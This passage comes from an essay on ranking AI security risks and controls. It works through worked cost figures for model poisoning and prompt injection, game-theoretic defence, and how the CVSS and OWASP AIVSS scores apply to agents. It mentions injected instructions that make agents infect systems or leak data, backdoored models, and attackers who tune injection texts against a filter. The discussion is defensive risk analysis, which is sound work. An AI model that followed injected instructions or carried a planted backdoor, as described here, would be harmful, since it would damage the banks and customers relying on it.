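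For two broad families of such curves, Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. This limit depends on the shape of the curve, though some security managers treat it as a budget rule. For other plausible curves the best amount is higher, and a curve can be constructed for which it is almost the whole expected loss.

### The same calculation for a developer

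Now take the developer whose model runs in 1,000 such banks, and count all the banks' losses. A poisoned model would cost $20 billion, and prompt injection costs $200 million a year. The developer can vet its training data, so its control removes 30% of the poisoning loss for $2 million. It can train the model to resist injection but can't limit what each bank's assistant may do, so it removes only 10% of the injection loss, for $5 million:

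poisoning: 0.001 × $20 billion × 0.30 ÷ $2 million = 3

prompt injection: $200 million × 0.10 ÷ $5 million = 4

Each dollar spent on defending against poisoning prevents 300 times as much loss for the developer as for the bank. The developer's loss is 1,000 times as large and the control removes six times the share of it, while the cost is only 20 times as high.

Injection still ranks first, but narrowly. If the yearly chance of poisoning is *p*, the return on the poisoning control is 3,000*p*, which exceeds the injection control's return of 4 when *p* is above about 0.13%. The order would change if the true chance were 0.15% instead of 0.1%. The two controls would tie if the poisoning control removed 40% of the loss instead of 30%. The bank's order is much more stable. Its poisoning control would pay for itself only if the yearly chance were above 10%, and would match the injection control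 only if the chance were at least 50%.

Nobody can estimate the chance of poisoning precisely enough to settle the developer's case. If the plausible range is 0.01% to 1%, the return ranges from 0.3 to 30. Waiting for more records won't help much. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.13% a year, analysts would need about 2,250 developer-years without a case, which would take 20 developers more than a century, and they would have to be sure of detecting every case.

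A break-even figure is still useful because judging whether the probability is above or below it is easier than estimating the exact probability, which is impossible.

### Losses that arrive together

Expected loss alone doesn't show how much danger a risk poses to a company. If injections hit the 1,000 banks independently, and no bank suffers more than one a year, the total annual loss will fall between about $187 million and $213 million in 95 years out of 100. A developer or an insurer can plan for that. Poisoning costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $20 billion in the other. Its expected loss is a tenth as large, but it could bankrupt the company.

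A deployment flaw such as EchoLeak can have the same effect if many customers share the software. An analyst therefore has to ask how many customers depend on the component that failed, whether it belongs to training, data handling or deployment.

A large loss may also fall mostly on other people. A developer worth $5 billion can't pay for $20 billion of damage. If it counts only what it could lose itself, its return on preventing poisoning drops from 3 to 0.75, so it has no financial reason to buy the control, even though the return to everyone affected is still 3. In *Improving Risk-Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, Cox (2009) criticises scoring systems that ignore such effects on others and the links between risks.

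Controls can be linked too. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that a priority list doesn't achieve the most benefit when the results of different controls are uncertain and correlated. Suppose three controls each have a 50% chance of preventing $100,000 of losses. Two are backdoor scanners that rely on the same unproven idea, so they work or fail together. The third is an unrelated network restriction. Any two controls have an expected saving of $100,000, but the two scanners have a 50% chance of saving nothing, compared with 25% for one scanner and the restriction. All three controls would get the same score on a priority list, so the list couldn't show why the mixed pair is safer. Cox recommends choosing controls as a set, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

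A list that pairs each risk with one control can undervalue a control that works against several risks. Suppose the bank's $20,000 injection control limits where the assistant can send data, and that it would also halve the loss from a poisoned model. The control would then avoid another $10,000 in losses on top of the original $100,000, which raises its return to 5.5. It would also reduce the poisoning loss ten times as much as the $100,000 control meant to prevent poisoning.

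### Late discovery and permanent harm

The cost of an event depends partly on how long it continues. If a poisoned model costs the bank $1 million a month, a $20 million loss means nobody notices for 20 months. Monitoring that revealed the problem after five months would cut the loss by 75% without making the attack less likely. That would be worth only $15,000 a year to the bank, because the attack is so rare. For the developer, with its 1,000 banks, it would be worth $15 million a year.

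Late discovery also makes attacks look less frequent than they are. If backdoors take three years to find, the cases found this year reflect how many attackers succeeded three years ago, when companies used fewer agents.

When an action could cause permanent harm, waiting can be worthwhile even if the action's expected value is positive. Say the bank would gain $50,000 a year for five years by fine-tuning its assistant on customer transcripts, but there is a 20% chance that someone will find a practical way to extract them, which would cost the bank $1 million.

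train now: 5 × $50,000 − 0.2 × $1 million = $50,000

wait a year: 0.8 × 4 × $50,000 = $160,000

The second line assumes that a year of research will show whether extraction is practical, and that the bank will train only if it isn't. By waiting, the bank gives up the first year's gain but avoids a leak that nobody could undo. It would have no reason to wait if it could withdraw the transcripts without harm after a bad result. The case for waiting is much weaker when the risk is a hijacked assistant sending a payment the bank can recover.

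### Attackers who change targets

Expected loss works well for accidents because a wrong database setting, unlike an attacker, doesn't respond to the bank's defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for failures in engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because attackers can gather information and study their options before they choose.

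Multiplying separate estimates can give the wrong answer. Suppose one in ten new injection texts gets past the bank's filter. An analyst who expects 20 attacks a year might predict two successes. But an attacker who can test texts on a copy of the filter will send only those that pass, and nearly all 20 will get through. Brown and Cox warn that asking analysts to allow for attackers' knowledge may be "worse than useless" if the attackers know things that the analysts don't.

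According to Rios and Rios Insua, Ezell and colleagues defend traditional methods such as event trees against this criticism. An event tree breaks an attack into steps and gives each a probability. These methods at least make a team write down its assumptions. Past frequencies may also be a fair guide to the risk from a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies without studying any of them.

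Defenders can also use game theory to work out which target an attacker would prefer, instead of guessing how likely an attack on each one is. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes applying Stackelberg security games to AI. In such a game, the defender first commits to a way of dividing limited resources among several targets. The attacker observes this choice and attacks the single target with the highest expected payoff.

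If the defender protects target *t* with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is

*c* × (payoff if protected) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if unprotected)

The defender chooses the probabilities knowing that the attacker will pick the best remaining option. In the simplest version, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

In an invented example, the bank's attacker has three targets: a payment tool worth $10 million, customer records worth $6 million, and fine-tuning data worth $2 million, because poisoning it takes longer and may not work. Attacking a protected target gains nothing. The bank's one security team can protect one target at a time.

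If most past attacks were on the payment tool, a ranking based on past frequencies might keep the team there permanently. The attacker would then take the customer records and gain $6 million. The bank does better if the team protects the payment tool 62.5% of the time and the records 37.5%, on a random schedule:

payment tool: 0.375 × $10 million = $3.75 million

customer records: 0.625 × $6 million = $3.75 million

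The attacker now gains the same on average from either target. The fine-tuning data needs no protection because it is worth only $2 million.

But suppose the bank increases its security staff by half. If it protects only the first two targets, it can reduce the attacker's expected gain from each to $1.9 million, which makes the fine-tuning data the best target. The bank should then devote a little time to protecting that data, even though poisoning has become neither easier nor more harmful. If attackers currently avoid poisoning because they have easier options, securing deployed systems could lead them to try it.

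Kim and colleagues describe three uses of the game. During post-training, a developer could use it to decide which human feedback to audit for poisoning, and vary the checks at random so that a dishonest contributor can't predict them. Before release, a company could use it to divide reviewers among subjects such as coding, where errors may be frequent but minor, and medicine, where they may be rare but serious. After release, it could help decide which of several models should handle each task, since attacks and failures will occur where the assignment is weakest.

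The six-page paper proposes these three uses but reports no experiments or results of its own. It treats each use as a separate game, so it doesn't show how to divide money between training and deployment. The case for the method comes from other fields. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals have used such games to plan patrols, and Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the games saved the US government more than $100 million.

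Airport patrols are easier to plan because the places to guard are fixed and their value is roughly known. The possible targets in a language model are open-ended, and their value changes as people find new uses and attacks. To calculate the payoffs, a developer would have to know how much damage each corrupted example could do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and add that reviewers should be assigned according to the worst outcomes rather than the average error, though nobody yet knows how to calculate those outcomes. They also accept that real attackers rarely see the whole defence, but they consider it cautious to plan for one who does, since a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should hold against a less informed one.

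Many attacks also take several steps. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) describes an attacker who knows which points in a computer network are protected and takes the best route around them. The defender protects the points that leave the attacker with the lowest chance of success. This is a reason to protect steps that many routes share. For the bank, one such step is the outgoing connection that a thief needs to receive customer records.

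*Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks* models a firm that faces targeted and opportunistic attacks at the same time. In this model, a firm with a limited budget does better to put most or all of it into defending against one kind of attack than to spread it across both. It should favour defending against targeted attacks if its systems are open and highly connected and the possible loss is large compared with the budget. This advice probably differs from the game's because the two kinds of attack come from different people, who are unlikely to switch to the other kind when their own stops working.

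### Why a severity score can't rank the risks

Security teams often set priorities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes these scores, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The published base score reflects only features of the flaw itself, not how often attackers use it or how much damage it could do to a particular organisation. Organisations can add that information themselves.

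OWASP has adapted CVSS for agents in AIVSS, a system still at version 0.8. An assessor starts with the CVSS score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools and how long it keeps memories. The factors raise the score by closing part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

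The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak defences and 0.67 with strong ones. An assessor without better information uses 0.97 and 1, so the defaults are pessimistic. Four of OWASP's ten worked examples show the effect:

| Scenario | CVSS | Sum of factors | AIVSS | Band |
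|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| A compromised software library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| An insider poisons a retrieval database and the agent leaks data | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Injections gradually steer an assistant into giving inaccurate results | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

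The first and last scenarios both involve prompt injection, but the consequences differ because the agents can do different things. Prompt injection as a class therefore has no single score. Practitioners ranked it first in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, yet it has both the lowest and highest scores in this table. The supply chain score likewise describes one library that runs malicious code, so it doesn't apply to poisoned web pages.

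AIVSS is more useful for deciding how to repair a particular agent. In the last scenario, the agent's features raise the score from 2.1 to 7.1, and OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than patching the underlying flaw.

The scores are also ordinal, so they rank flaws without measuring how much worse one is than another. A flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as harmful as one that scores 4, so multiplying a score by a frequency doesn't give an expected loss. OWASP tells assessors not to average scores and to treat findings in the same band as equal. Seven of its ten examples are rated critical and the other three high, so the ratings do little to help a company choose among them.

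The formula also can't represent very effective defences. Strong defences reduce a score by a third at most, even if they remove 95% of the expected loss. OWASP chose that limit because agents behave unpredictably, and calls it provisional until companies report how well their defences work.

### Average loss or worst case

Some people reject expected loss for catastrophic risks and would instead choose the plan with the least bad worst outcome. Applied strictly, this rule gives strange results. The bank's worst outcome is a poisoned model that costs $20 million. If the $100,000 control would reduce that loss to $19 million, the bank would have to buy it instead of the two controls that cost $80,000 and avoid $280,000 of loss every year. The rule also lets anyone claim the budget by describing a worse disaster, however unlikely.

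The NVD uses a mild form of worst-case reasoning. When a company announces a flaw without giving details, the NVD assigns it a score of 10.0. This protects users if the company has played down a serious flaw, but it also gives the vaguest announcements the highest score. The rule does little lasting harm because the NVD can correct the score once someone supplies the details, whereas a company that has spent its yearly budget on an imagined disaster can't get the money back.

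Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* presents the case for judging feared attacks by their average harm. The yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack is similar to that of dying in an accident with a home appliance, so it doesn't justify a large increase in spending. In the United States and Canada, deaths from terrorism would have to rise 35-fold before the risk approached the usual limit of what people accept. Like the developer's 0.13%, the 35-fold rise is a break-even figure, and readers can judge how likely it is.

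The objection is that past averages are least reliable for these risks, because the averages already include the effect of existing security and a short record may contain none of the disasters that make up most of the expected loss. A 0.1% chance of losing $20 billion also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $20 million, but few companies would consider the two equal if the larger loss could ruin them.

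Economists often allow for this by assuming that each lost dollar does more harm as a company gets poorer, for example by valuing wealth by its logarithm. A developer worth $30 billion that would bear the whole $20 billion loss should then be willing to pay about $33 million a year to avoid the 0.1% risk, instead of $20 million. The return on its poisoning control rises from 3 to about 4.9, while the return on the injection control stays close to 4, so even this modest caution puts poisoning first. But this depends on the guessed 0.1%. If the true chance were 0.05%, the poisoning control would return about 2.5, and injection would come first again.

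A company can avoid some of the guessing by deciding how large a loss it could survive. It first pays for whatever keeps the largest possible loss below that limit, then ranks everything else by return per dollar. The bank could do this cheaply by having ordinary software cap the total its assistant can pay out in a day, which works even if nobody knows how likely an attack is. The developer has no similar way to cap the damage a poisoned model could do in 1,000 banks, so this rule could require it to buy very expensive protection against an event that may never happen.
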